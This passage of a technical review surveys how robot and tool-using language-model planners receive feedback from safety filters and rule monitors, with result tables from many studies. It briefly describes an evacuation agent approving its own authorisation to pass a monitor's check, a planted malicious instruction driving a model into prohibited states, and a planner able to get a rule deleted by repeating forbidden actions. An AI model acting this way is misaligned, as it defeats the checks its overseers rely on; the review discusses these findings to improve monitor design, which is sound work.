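| Progress | Almost still for 2 seconds, 4 metres from the goal | Robot's position and speed |
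| Active constraint | Keep out of the wall | The constraint whose λ is positive |
| Remaining margin | 2 centimetres | h |
| Blocked direction | Towards larger x | The opposite of (L_g h)^T |
| Obstacle's extent | Along x = −1, from y = −2 to y = 2 | Obstacle map |

The last row matters most for choosing a waypoint, but the filter's equations do not contain it. In front of the wall, h is −1 − x whatever the wall's length, so the software has to look up the ends of the wall in the map or sensor data it used to build the constraint.

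With the extent, the planner can work out where to go. Suppose it picks a waypoint (a, b) to the left of the wall and above its midline. The straight line from there to the goal at (3, 0) crosses x = −1 at a height of 4b/(3 − a). For a clearance c beyond the wall's end, this height must be at least 2 + c, so

b ≥ (2 + c)(3 − a)/4

With a = −1.5 and a clearance of 0.3 metres, b must be at least 2.59, so the waypoint (−1.5, 3) qualifies. The waypoint (−1.5, 2.2) fails even though it lies beyond the end of the wall, because the line from it crosses x = −1 at 1.96. The robot would meet the wall four centimetres below its end and slide back to the middle. If the message gave only the blocked direction, the planner would have to guess how far to go, and a guess of one metre to the side would fail in the same way.

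The filter's values need to be converted before they go into a message. For the laptop on the dining table, h was a squared distance minus a squared radius. Half a metre from the laptop's centre, h is 0.16, but the planner needs the actual gap to the keep-out circle, which is 20 centimetres. λ depends on how h is scaled. If a programmer multiplies h by ten, λ becomes ten times smaller, even though the filter behaves exactly as before (with a constant α). To compare constraints, the software should use λ|L_g h|, the speed that each constraint contributes to the correction.

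When the robot is in a corner, two constraints are active at once, and the message should name both. Otherwise the planner might choose a waypoint that is along the first wall but on the other side of the second.

The closest published match to such a message is in *EFLUX* (2026), a system in which a language model plans waypoints for a formation of robots. Ordinary software checks each plan and records the type of constraint violated, the robots or obstacles involved, the waypoint or path segment, and the size of the clearance error. These records go into the model's next prompt. If the plan is nearly right, the prompt asks for small edits to the offending waypoints rather than a new plan. However, the records come from a check of the plan, not from a barrier filter acting on a moving robot. Such a check could reject the straight line through the wall before the robot set off, if the wall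 was on the map.

### Keeping up with a slow planner

The software should send the planner one message per problem. It can group all corrections that have the same active constraints, and send nothing more about them until the planner issues a new command or the constraints change. Each message also needs a timestamp, so that the planner can check whether the obstacle is still there before acting on the message.

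Many problems need no message, because simpler software can solve them. *EFLUX* first tries to move the waypoints slightly by numerical optimisation, and keeps the result only if the plan's violation score does not rise. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar repair inside the filter. A vision-language-action model predicts a short run of movements at a time, so the software can detect that an obstacle blocks the predicted path. It then plots a route round the obstacle and back to the path, and adds this to the quadratic program as a preference, while the barrier condition remains a hard constraint. On SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with obstacles, this improved collision avoidance and task success over an earlier filter called AEGIS.

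*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) tests how often to consult a language model. Its simulated warehouse robot has no separate filter. The robot's controller plans four seconds ahead with obstacles as hard constraints, and the robot freezes in front of large unmapped obstacles much as the filtered robot does at the wall. Every two seconds, software summarises the last five seconds in a report of about forty fields, such as how long the robot has stood still, which obstacles block its route and which remedies it has already tried. The fields give evidence but no verdicts such as "stuck". A supervisor then chooses one of six responses: replan the route, wait, turn to face the route, rejoin the route, call a person, or carry on. The robot keeps running while it waits for the answer.

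The supervisor can be a language model (GPT-6 Luna), a set of handwritten rules, or a decision tree that copies answers the model has given in more than one episode. The researchers tested each on 20 new layouts where the controller always failed on its own. They counted a layout as a success if the robot reached its goal, or called a person when there was no way through.

| Supervisor | Successes out of 20 | Model calls per run |
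|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Handwritten rules | 18 | 0 |
| Language model at every report | 16.3 | 24.6 |
| Decision tree learned from the model | 18.3 | 0 |

The figures for the language model and the tree are averages of three runs, and a difference of two layouts is small, but asking the model every time brought no benefit over fixed rules. The model's answers also took effect about 1.6 seconds after the report they were based on. The tree reached the goal in a tenth fewer steps than the rules because it had learned to replan for a blocked route before the robot stopped. That early warning depended on a favorable simulation, in which the report was based on checking the whole route against the true map.

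Ceder and colleagues also measured which interventions were worthwhile. After each training episode, they reran the simulation with one response replaced by "carry on" and compared the outcomes. In the full method, only 41% of the responses were necessary. The model's first rule for a pedestrian on the route was to wait, but in the replays the robot did just as well without waiting. The rule had looked successful because the robot always started moving again once the pedestrian had left. Versions that kept the rule waited about 500 times over 200 layouts, compared with 148 times for the handwritten rules, and sometimes ran out of time. A designer could use the same replays to set the thresholds for reporting a filter's corrections, by counting the reports that made no difference.

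### A language model for robots in deadlock

*Foundation Models to the Rescue* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that calls a language model only when robots are stuck. The robots must stay within communication range of one another, so one stuck robot holds up the whole team. A neural network trained together with a barrier function drives the robots, keeping them connected and away from obstacles and each other.

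The system declares a deadlock when the team's average speed is below 0.2 and its average distance from the goals is above 0.4, in the simulation's units. It then sends a prompt with three parts. The first explains the task and states that the robots are in deadlock. The second describes the scene. A text model receives the number of robots, the safety and communication radii, the robots' positions and goals, and the positions of all obstacle points their laser scanners have detected so far. A vision-language model receives an overhead picture of the scene, with the positions and goals in text. The third part specifies that the answer must contain a leader and a list of waypoints in a JSON object, a standard text format for data. In one example, Claude 3 Opus chose robot 1 and the waypoints (2.8, 4.5), (5.5, 4.5) and (5.5, 7.9).

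The leader heads for the waypoints, and each of the other robots follows one nearby. In teams of ten or more, a fixed rule picks the leader and splits the team into groups with their own leaders, so the model supplies only the waypoints. Each assignment lasts 100 steps, or 30 seconds of simulated time, before the system can call the model again, so a run of 3,000 steps needs at most 30 calls. The low-level policy keeps enforcing safety and connectivity, so a bad waypoint should waste time rather than cause a collision, as long as the network has learned a valid barrier function.

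Garg and colleagues tested the system in 20 "Room" environments with five robots and walls placed so that the low-level policy always got stuck. They also used 20 mazes with 25 robots and 100 obstacles, and 11 mazes with 50 robots and 375 obstacles. Without a high-level planner, no robots reached their goals in any of these environments. The two baselines were A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path on a grid, and a planner that chose the leader and waypoints at random.

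In the rooms, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus, all using text input, brought more robots to their goals on average than A* did. In the large mazes, most of the models beat A*. Random choices brought fewer than half of the robots to their goals in every setting. Text models did better than vision-language models (Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) and needed about as many calls or fewer. However, the text prompts grew with every new obstacle point, while an image took about 1,000 tokens regardless of the scene. In the mazes with 50 robots, the prompts were too long for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. A trial with four real wheeled robots and GPT-3.5 succeeded where the low-level policy alone got stuck.

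In one comparison relevant to report length, the researchers cut the obstacle list to the latest 50 points for text models and the latest 100 for vision-language models. This reduced tokens at least tenfold for text models. Most models did worse with the shorter list, but GPT-4 Turbo with text and GPT-4o with pictures did better. The paper's statements about Claude 3 Sonnet contradict each other. All of these models are now old, so their ranking doesn't indicate how current models would rank, and a current model might well handle the longer list.

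Garg and colleagues cite the models' response time and sensitivity to prompt wording as weaknesses. They also doubt that average speed is the best trigger, since the planner could intervene sooner if the system could predict deadlocks. In an appendix, they argue that the robots cannot remain in deadlock, but the argument only shows that some robot will start moving again, not that the robots will reach their goals.

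The prompt also leaves out the reason for the stop. A robot may have halted because a wall is in front of it, or because one more step would take it out of range of a team-mate. The first calls for a detour and the second for moving the team-mate. The low-level controller has both constraints built in, but the model has to infer from the coordinates which one applies. That may be easy for a physical wall, but not for a keep-out zone, which a laser scanner can't detect.

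### Commands checked by reachability

Another group of systems checks a language model's commands by computing where they could take the robot. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o steers a small wheeled robot by proposing speeds and turning rates for the next three steps. A safety layer uses recorded driving data to compute a region that contains every position the robot could reach under that plan, allowing for noise. If the region touches an obstacle, the layer adjusts the plan by gradient descent, changing it little by little to reduce the overlap. If that fails, the robot falls back on its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop. The check took 0.04 to 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and steps, and there were no collisions in the tests.

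GPT-4o receives no information about the safety layer's corrections. Each request is independent of earlier ones and contains the robot's position and heading, its laser readings and the distance to the goal. These hardly change after a forced stop, so the model will probably propose much the same plan again. Hafez and colleagues told the model to keep its speed above 0.1 metres per second because it otherwise tended to choose zero, though the safety layer could still stop the robot. They present the lack of memory as an advantage for consistency, but list feedback from the reachability analysis as future work.

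Two members of that team extended the idea to a pair of robots in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026). A four-legged robot with a camera shares what it sees with a small car that has no camera. One model, Qwen2.5-VL, describes the camera image, and software turns the description into obstacles and a corridor of safe floor. A second model, Qwen3, proposes an action such as "proceed" or "avoid and proceed". The reachability check then tests whether each robot's possible positions stay clear of obstacles, inside the corridor and away from the other robot.

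- If all three conditions hold, the command goes to the robot.
- If the only fault is that the robot might leave the corridor, the verdict is REPLAN.
- If it might hit an obstacle, the verdict is STOP. For a possible collision between the robots, the paper's decision rule gives STOP and its algorithm gives HOLD.
- If the data are out of date or the scene description is malformed, the robot gets a HOLD or a STOP.

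These verdicts would work well as a short report to the planner. In a stairwell test scene, the check did not approve motion in any of the 361 cycles. No obstacle was in the way, but every candidate path left the corridor. REPLAN would indicate to a planner that waiting is pointless there, whereas waiting may be worthwhile after a STOP for a pedestrian. But the verdicts go to the robots. The inputs listed for Qwen3 are the scene description and the robots' states, so at the stairwell it could repeatedly propose "proceed" without receiving the reason for the rejection.

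Across the four test scenes, the check approved motion in 39.8% of 1,953 cycles. Dwedar and colleagues count every other cycle as an override of the language model. That count is doubtful because most cycles must have reused an earlier proposal. The cycles ran 30 times a second, and the design budgets 1.2 seconds, or 36 cycles, for one pass through the whole system. The results also record refusals as WAIT and CAUTION, which are not among the defined verdicts, so they do not show how often each reason for refusal applied.

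Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-LLM*, come nearer to a barrier function. Their language model directs a simulated drone that chases another drone, and its output is a general direction, not an exact velocity. The software treats each direction as a cone, for example 10 degrees for precise tracking and 60 for emergency evasion, and computes

h = min(distance to obstacle − obstacle's radius) − safety margin

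where the minimum covers every heading in the cone and every obstacle. If the direction is safe, a controller trained by reinforcement learning flies the drone. If it is hazardous, a second language model takes over and steers clear, using the first one's avoidance plan. The result of the check thus determines which controller acts. In the design that Zhao and colleagues describe, the value of h and the obstacle responsible do not go back to the first model as a reason to plan again.

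### Where SAFER's feedback comes from

SAFER, a system that Khan and colleagues tested on two mobile robots, has both a barrier function and safety feedback in words. The feedback comes from a second language model, not from the barrier function. The first model writes a plan, the second compares it with a list of safety rules and comments on it, and the first revises it. All this happens before the parsers set up the barrier functions and the robot moves. The paper describes no path from the barrier function back to either model, and nothing indicates that the module for failed actions reads the filter's corrections.

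In SAFER's main results, on 40 simulated tasks, the system with GPT-4o had 47% fewer safety violations than GPT-4o planning alone. With DeepSeek-R1 it had 77.5% fewer, but the comparison was still with GPT-4o alone, so part of that gain may come from the change of model. In both cases another language model counted the violations by reading the plans. The results are evidence that a second model's comments improve written plans, but they don't show what a planner would do with a report from a motion filter.

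*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, also presents barrier filters as a way to override or adjust a model's commands before they reach the motors. Systems such as that of Feng and colleagues turn language into new constraints for the filter. Preprint searches in December 2026 found no system that sends a barrier function's own data, such as the active constraint, the margin or the blocked direction, back to a language-model planner. Nobody appears to have compared how often a robot reaches its goal when the same planner, facing the same set of walls, receives no message, only a notice of deadlock, or the full message.

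## Replanning after a broken rule is reported

A rule monitor usually enforces rules that somebody first wrote in English, so when it refuses a step, the software can tell the planner in words which rule was broken. Since 2023 several research groups have built planners that receive such reports and tested them, mostly in simulated homes, games and planning problems. One set of trials used a real robot. None of these planners worked above a motion filter.

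### How the Safety Chip refuses a step

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, added a rule monitor to a household planner that ran on GPT-4. A person first writes each rule in English, for example "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". GPT-4 finds the words for objects and places, and software matches them to a list of known objects. GPT-4 then translates the remaining pattern, "Don't pick up A before putting B in C", into temporal logic, and the software puts the objects back in:

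(not holding the pie) until (fish in the fridge)

An expert in temporal logic checks the result. The "until" in this formula shows why the check is necessary. The English sentence needs only the weak form of "until", while the strong form would also require the robot to put the fish in the fridge at some point. The paper's diagram of this example uses the strong symbol, but its appendix uses the weak one for similar sentences.

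Software joins the approved formulas with "and", then turns them into a single automaton. The monitor tracks facts such as "the robot is in the bathroom" and predicts how the next step will change them. It rejects a step that would make it impossible to satisfy all the rules. It also checks the rules when the planner reports that the task is done, because a rule such as "close the fridge if you have opened it" may still be unmet.

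After a rejection, the software sends GPT-4 a separate prompt with the rules in English, the earlier steps, the rejected step, and the facts before and after it. The automaton has already determined that the step breaks a rule, so GPT-4 only writes a short explanation. The software adds this to the planner's prompt as an error message, and the planner chooses again.

In the paper's main example, a robot in the kitchen is told to go to the toilet. One rule requires it to enter the living room before the bathroom, and another requires it to enter the bedroom before the living room. The planner starts without knowing either rule.

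1. The planner proposes walking to the bathroom. This would make "in the bathroom" true before "in the living room" has ever been true, so the automaton rejects it. The error message quotes the rule about the living room.
2. The planner proposes walking to the living room. The automaton rejects this too, and the message explains that the robot has not yet entered the bedroom.
3. The planner proposes the bedroom, the living room, the bathroom and the toilet, in that order. The monitor accepts every step and the final "done".

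The robot never takes a forbidden step, but the planner learns each rule only when a step is refused for breaking it. GPT-4 had both rules when it wrote the first explanation, but it mentioned only the one just broken. If the message had included both, the planner could have sent the robot straight to the bedroom.

A longer example, with ten rules, shows that the explanation can also omit information the planner needs immediately. The robot has to deliver a book to a bookshelf. On its way to fetch the book, it passes through a hallway, and the rules then require it to visit a statue later. When the planner first signals that it is done, the monitor rejects this. The explanation lists a television the robot still has to visit and some undelivered mail, but not the statue. The planner handles the mail and the television and signals again that it is done, but the monitor rejects this too, now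 because of the statue. The automaton was right both times, but the incomplete explanation led to an extra round.

### Results in simulation and on a Spot robot

Yang and colleagues ran 20 household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator of ordinary homes, with one to five rules per task. Each prompt included a worked example with the correct steps for the same goal, worded differently, so the rules were the main difficulty. The "Four Room" setting had only rules about visiting rooms. "Mobile Manipulation" added rules about opening, holding or switching on objects, and its homes had about 105 objects each. In the table, success means the final state matched the goal, and safety means the run broke no rule.

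| Planner | Four Room: success | Four Room: safety | Mobile Manipulation: success | Mobile Manipulation: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, reworded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

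GPT-4 finished nearly every task when the rules were only in its prompt, but it broke a rule in roughly four runs out of ten. Wording the rules more precisely hardly helped, so ambiguity was not the main cause. The expert check of the formulas made a large difference, because without it mistranslated rules let some violations through and blocked steps that the tasks needed.

The researchers then tried two tasks on Spot, a four-legged robot, in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. They applied up to ten rules at a time and ran each task twice. The Safety Chip reached 98% success and 100% safety. The planner with rules in its prompt also reached 98% success but only 34% safety, and it broke at least one rule in every run with more than five rules. Code as Policies, which has the language model write the whole plan as a program, reached 53% success and 55% safety.

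In three further trials, the rules contradicted the task. Both comparison systems went ahead with the task and broke the rules, while the Safety Chip system aborted without entering a forbidden state. Yang and colleagues do not explain what triggered the abort. The automaton contains only the rules, so it can reject forbidden steps but can't show that the task is impossible under those rules. Presumably the planner aborted after receiving the refusals, but three trials are too few to judge how reliably it would do so.

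### What the automaton guarantees and what the explanation adds

The 100% safety rates follow almost directly from the design. A monitor that checks every step before the robot takes it will prevent every forbidden step, whatever the planner proposes, if the formula expresses what the person meant and the monitor has the right facts and correctly predicts each step's effects. In VirtualHome, the simulator supplied the facts. For the real robot, the researchers assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures.

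The guarantee is weaker for rules that require something to happen later. The monitor can reject "done" until the robot has visited the statue, but it cannot send the robot there. The planner has to work out what is missing, and a rejection without a reason would give it very little information about that.

Yang and colleagues argue for explaining blocked steps because blocking alone leaves the planner's prompt unchanged, so the planner will probably propose something similar again. That is plausible, but their study doesn't test blocking without explanation. The prompt-only planner can't serve as that comparison because it has no monitor and receives all the rules at the start. The 98% success rate therefore reflects blocking and explaining together. Some of the tasks might have gone just as well without explanations, particularly those with only three other rooms to try.

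### Returning the sequence that breaks the rule

When one robot acts alone, the rejected step is enough to describe the problem. With several robots, a plan may break a rule only if events happen in a certain order. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the whole plan before any robot moves and returns an example of how it could break a rule.

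The planner, GPT-5, divides assembly work among two to four robots. For each task, it lists the tasks that must finish first. Tasks that don't depend on each other may run in either order or at the same time, so a single plan allows many sequences of events. The checker builds an automaton that contains all these sequences and searches it for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns that sequence as a witness trace.

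In one example, a robot must carry a pin to the assembly station before another robot carries a gear there. GPT-5's plan requires only that a robot pick up the gear before it is carried to the station. In the witness trace, the gear leaves before the pin. GPT-5 receives this trace, its plan, the rule, and a list of the available robots, functions and locations. It also receives a format for the corrected plan, which includes a reason for each change. It can repair the plan by adding the pin's delivery to the tasks that must finish before a robot carries the gear.

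The baseline was GPT-5 with the same rules in its prompt and no checker. Each scenario had 20 trials, with at most five repairs per trial.

| Robots / parts / rules | Rules satisfied, prompt only | Rules satisfied, with repairs | Average repairs | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 3 / 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 0.1 s |
| 3 / 4 / 3 | 75.9% | 91.7% | 2.2 | 1.5 s |
| 4 / 6 / 4 | 50% | 86.3% | 3.9 | 25.5 s |

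In the baseline, a much newer model than Yang and colleagues' GPT-4 still broke many rules that were in its prompt. The repaired plans were better, but in the largest scenario 11 of the 80 rule checks (four rules in 20 trials) still failed. Lim and colleagues attribute these failures to GPT-5, which had to interpret the trace and write the correction itself. The checker can still hold back a plan that breaks a rule, so these percentages measure how well GPT-5 repairs its plans, not how often robots would break rules on the factory floor.

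The comparison also doesn't show how much the witness trace itself helped, because the baseline didn't include a second attempt. A message that named the rule without a trace might have produced some of the same improvement. Finding the trace also takes much more computation in larger plans. The checker explored 170 states in the smallest scenario and 14,618 in the largest.

### Warning the planner before it breaks a rule

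Some violations build up gradually through steps that are each allowed. For example, a robot may turn on a stove, leave the kitchen on another errand and stay away too long. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of such violations in advance.

Their software describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. From recorded runs, the software counts how often one state follows another and estimates the probability of each transition:

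P(next state is j, given state i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i)

Here n_ij is the number of times state j followed state i, n_i is the number of recorded transitions out of i, and k_i is the number of states that could possibly follow i. Adding 1 to each count prevents the software from treating a possible transition as impossible just because it is missing from the recordings. The resulting model is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The software uses it to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

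In the stove example, the agent plans to leave the kitchen, with a 0.86 probability of staying safe, below the threshold of 0.9. The planner then receives an alert with the rule, the current state, and the risky transition and its probability. It might respond by turning off the stove first. The alert is only advice and does not block the step. In a second mode, the software stops the run and sends no alert.

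Wang and colleagues compared the two modes on simulated household tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The baseline was the same agent without monitoring.

| Response to predicted risk | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
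| Alert below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the agent completed more than four times as many tasks with alerts as with stops, but it also had more than five times as many unsafe runs. A fairer comparison is with a more lenient stopping rule. Stopping only below 0.3 led to about as many completed tasks as the alert did, but twice as many unsafe runs. The alert therefore did more than make the monitor less strict, and the agent often used it to change its plan.

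With alerts, the agent didn't always find a plan that worked. Without monitoring, the shares of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, which suggests that no run counted as both. If so, about 38% of the runs with alerts were neither unsafe nor complete. The probabilities behind the alerts are rough because the researchers recorded only 30 runs per task. They calculate that a formal guarantee for the household models would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The experiment also didn't test blocking the risky step, sending the alert and letting the agent continue, which is how the Safety Chip works.

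### Rules that the system learns from its failures

In the systems so far, people supply the rules. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, have a second language model write them. The planner, GPT-4.1, chooses one action at a time, and a monitor checks it against the current rules. If the action breaks one, the monitor identifies the rule and the planner chooses again. After a run, the second model, o3-mini, reviews what happened and proposes new rules of the form

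always: if (condition now), then next (do, or do not do, this action)

Most of the learned rules prevent wasted or impossible actions rather than harm. For example, one rule forbids an agent in the game Minecraft from making a wooden pickaxe if it already has one.

The baseline was Inner Monologue, an existing planner that receives feedback from its environment after each action. On 100 simulated household tasks, adding LogicGuard raised the completion rate from 47% to 72%. However, the planner retried failed tasks up to twice after o3-mini had learned from them, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. In Minecraft, where the goal was to mine a diamond, Inner Monologue alone succeeded in four of five runs and averaged 45.5 actions. With LogicGuard, it succeeded in all five and averaged 35.8 actions, and the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%.

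LogicGuard deletes a rule if the planner breaks it too often. This protects the agent from bad rules generated by o3-mini. If the same method were applied to a genuine safety rule, the planner would be able to get the rule deleted by repeating the forbidden action.

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) screens learned rules before using them. A language model studies failed and successful runs, picks one of six rule types, fills in the details, and writes a message for the planner. Fixed software then turns the rule into a monitor and replays the recorded runs. It rejects the rule as useless if it would have blocked something in fewer than 30% of the failed runs, and as harmful if it would have blocked more than 15% of the actions that had an effect or more than 10% of the actions in successful runs.

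The researchers tested the system in four text-based environments and reported violation rates for two of them, a simulation of school science experiments (ScienceWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). In some ScienceWorld tasks, the agent must select the thermometer before the object to measure, and the wrong order can end the run immediately. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-flash, and the baseline was the same agent without the learned rules. The monitor reduced the share of runs with a violation from 70% to 0% in ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% in WebShop. Scores, out of 100, rose by 10.1 and 8.0 points. Putting the same rules in the prompt instead left violations at 70% and 39%.

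The count of zero violations for ScienceWorld covers only rules about what to select. A broader count also includes 78 violations of a rule against pointless repetition, all of them repeated commands to look around. In a separate test over three sets of runs, the full system had a violation rate of 16.7%.

Zhao and colleagues also come closer than the other studies to separating the message from the block. They ran 60 ScienceWorld episodes per setting with GPT-4.1-mini:

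- The rule in the prompt from the start left violations largely unchanged, and the score fell by 5.1 points.
- A message after each violation, without blocking, raised the score by 5.7 points, but violations continued.
- Blocking removed all violations.
- Blocking together with the message also removed them, and gave the largest gain in score, 8.6 points.

The same message was more useful just after a mistake than at the start of the task, but only blocking the forbidden action ensured that the agent followed the rule. The message seems to have helped the agent choose a better action once the forbidden one was blocked.

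Even then, the agent often failed to find a permitted action quickly. After a refusal, it had two more tries with the exact rule in its prompt. It corrected itself in 88.1% of cases in WebShop but only 35.1% in ScienceWorld. Handwritten rules produced nearly the same rates, 85.3% and 33.1%, so the wording of the learned messages probably didn't cause the failures. Since the rates differ so much between the two environments, a correction rate measured on one kind of task doesn't reliably predict the rate on another.

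### Refusals in a simulated medical evacuation

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) measured on a larger scale what happens after a refusal. Their simulated agent plans the evacuation of casualties by calling software tools. It may send a casualty's medical record only to approved facilities, and only after command has authorised the release. A monitor tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if it breaks no rule. A refusal includes the type of rule the call broke, such as a rule about places or the order of events.

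The main experiment used 400 randomly varied episodes and a deterministic planner, an ordinary program with fixed responses. The planner searches for the fastest evacuation and has no information about the release rules. If a refusal concerns the place, the planner tries the next facility. If it concerns the order of events, the planner requests the missing authorisation and tries again.

Without the monitor, this planner broke a rule in 77.0% of episodes and delivered the record in every episode. With the monitor, it never broke a rule, but its delivery rate fell to 85.0%. The monitor refused at least one call in 308 episodes. The planner then delivered the record properly in 248 of these (80.5%) and abandoned the other 60. Enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

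In all 60 abandoned episodes, no approved facility was within reach. The planner therefore succeeded after a refusal whenever success was possible, and the 80.5% reflects how often the researchers' random scenarios offered a permitted way to finish. A language model would have to interpret the refusal and choose a response, whereas this planner's program handled both steps. The experiment measures the effect of enforcement when the planner responds correctly, but does not estimate how often a language model would do so.

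A much smaller test did use a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 12 episodes per condition. When the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the input, the model reached a prohibited state in six episodes without the monitor and in none with it. In ordinary episodes, which had no planted instruction, it reached one in a single episode without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor refused an average of 4.6 calls per ordinary episode, even though the model rarely reached a prohibited state without it. Kekatos and colleagues do not report how often the model finished its task after a refusal.

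The researchers also found that an agent could pass the monitor's check without following the rule. The agent had access to the tool for granting authorisation, so it could approve its own request and then send the record. The monitor checked only that an authorisation existed. The researchers changed it to record who had issued each authorisation and to ignore any from the agent, then repeated the experiments. Without that change, a planner that responded to "authorisation missing" by issuing its own would have appeared to recover successfully.

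## How much a refusal should tell the planner

The Safety Chip's results reflect the combined effect of refusals and explanations. Research on software agents comes closer to separating the two. Several groups have compared shorter and longer refusal messages in simulated shops, airlines and offices, where the agents act by calling software tools and do not control robots.

### Why planners repeat refused steps

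Suppose a planner draws each proposal at random, and the filter refuses each one with probability p, whatever came before. Write R for the average number of refusals before an allowed proposal. If the filter refuses the first proposal, that adds one refusal and leaves the planner where it started, so

R = p(1 + R), which gives R = p/(1 − p)

If the filter refuses each proposal with probability p = 0.9, the planner receives nine refusals on average before a proposal is allowed, compared with about 0.43 at p = 0.3. Bajrami and colleagues measured 4.4 seconds per command for GPT-4o-mini. At that speed, an allowed step would take 44 seconds on average at p = 0.9 and about six seconds at p = 0.3. A refusal message shortens this wait only if it makes the planner more likely to propose something the filter allows.

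In practice, a planner's proposals are not independent of one another. If the software always picks the model's most probable next word and the prompt has not changed, the model writes the same step again and the filter refuses it indefinitely. GPT-4o comes close to this in the wheeled-robot system of Hafez and colleagues.

Adding the refusal to the prompt changes the planner's next output, but sometimes by making it more likely to repeat the refused action. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six small language models were to repeat a failed tool call. The call's average probability among four candidates rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 when the prompt included the call and its error message. When the models always chose the most probable word, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

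To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that did not indicate success or failure. 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from the text of the failed call, which the models tended to copy. An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not reduce the effect. Deleting the failed attempt was worse than leaving it in, because it restored the prompt that had produced the mistake. The best change to the prompt was replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong, which removed 76% of the effect.

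These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and within each model family the larger one copied less. The study also covers failed calls, not safety refusals. Still, the remedy takes almost no effort, because a report to a robot's planner could describe the problem ("the straight route to the lamp passes over the laptop") without repeating the refused command word for word.

### A bare refusal compared with a reason

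*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of what giving a reason adds to a refusal. Its agents handled requests from simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The researchers turned the checkable parts of each company's policy into 45 rules in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. A rule might require the agent to identify the customer before changing an order, or to get the customer's confirmation before an exchange. A monitor let a tool call through only if a permission covered it, every requirement held and no evidence was missing. The researchers proved that the monitor's decisions always match the logical meaning of the rules as written.

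Each of five Qwen models worked through 278 tasks under three conditions:

- no monitor
- the monitor with a bare refusal, which stated only that the call had not run
- the monitor with feedback, which named the broken rule and added a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange"

A recovery means that the agent met the missing requirement and then completed the refused action.

| Model | Refused calls: bare | Refused calls: feedback | Recoveries: bare | Recoveries: feedback | Task success: bare | Task success: feedback |
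|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 426 | 383 | 5 | 5 | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 271 | 144 | 8 | 13 | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91 | 62 | 9 | 12 | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88 | 57 | 9 | 8 | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 107 | 73 | 3 | 10 | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All | 983 | 719 | 34 | 48 | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Feedback clearly reduced repetition. In 30% of cases after a bare refusal, the agent's next attempt at the action repeated the same call and was refused again. With feedback, this fell to 22%. The smallest model repeated refused calls just as often with feedback as without.

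With the message, recoveries rose from 5.5% to 9.1% of refused actions (p = 0.02). The evidence that it improved task success is weaker. Success rose by two points (p = 0.13), to slightly below the 72.7% that the agents reached without a monitor.

The largest model did worse with feedback, but Sankar and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the messages caused the drop. The model solved 43 tasks with bare refusals but not with feedback, and in 35 of those the agent with feedback had never received a refusal. Each task ran once under each condition, with a simulated customer whose answers varied, so the two runs could diverge before the monitor intervened. The same variation affects the other four models, so their gains of two to six points are also uncertain.

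Even with feedback, the agents failed to recover more than nine in ten refused actions. That sounds worse than it is, because many refused actions could not or should not have gone ahead. Across both monitored conditions, the 1,613 refusals under the rules called for these remedies:

| What the agent needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A different tool, because the call was to one on the customer's own device | 534 |
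| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different values in the call | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

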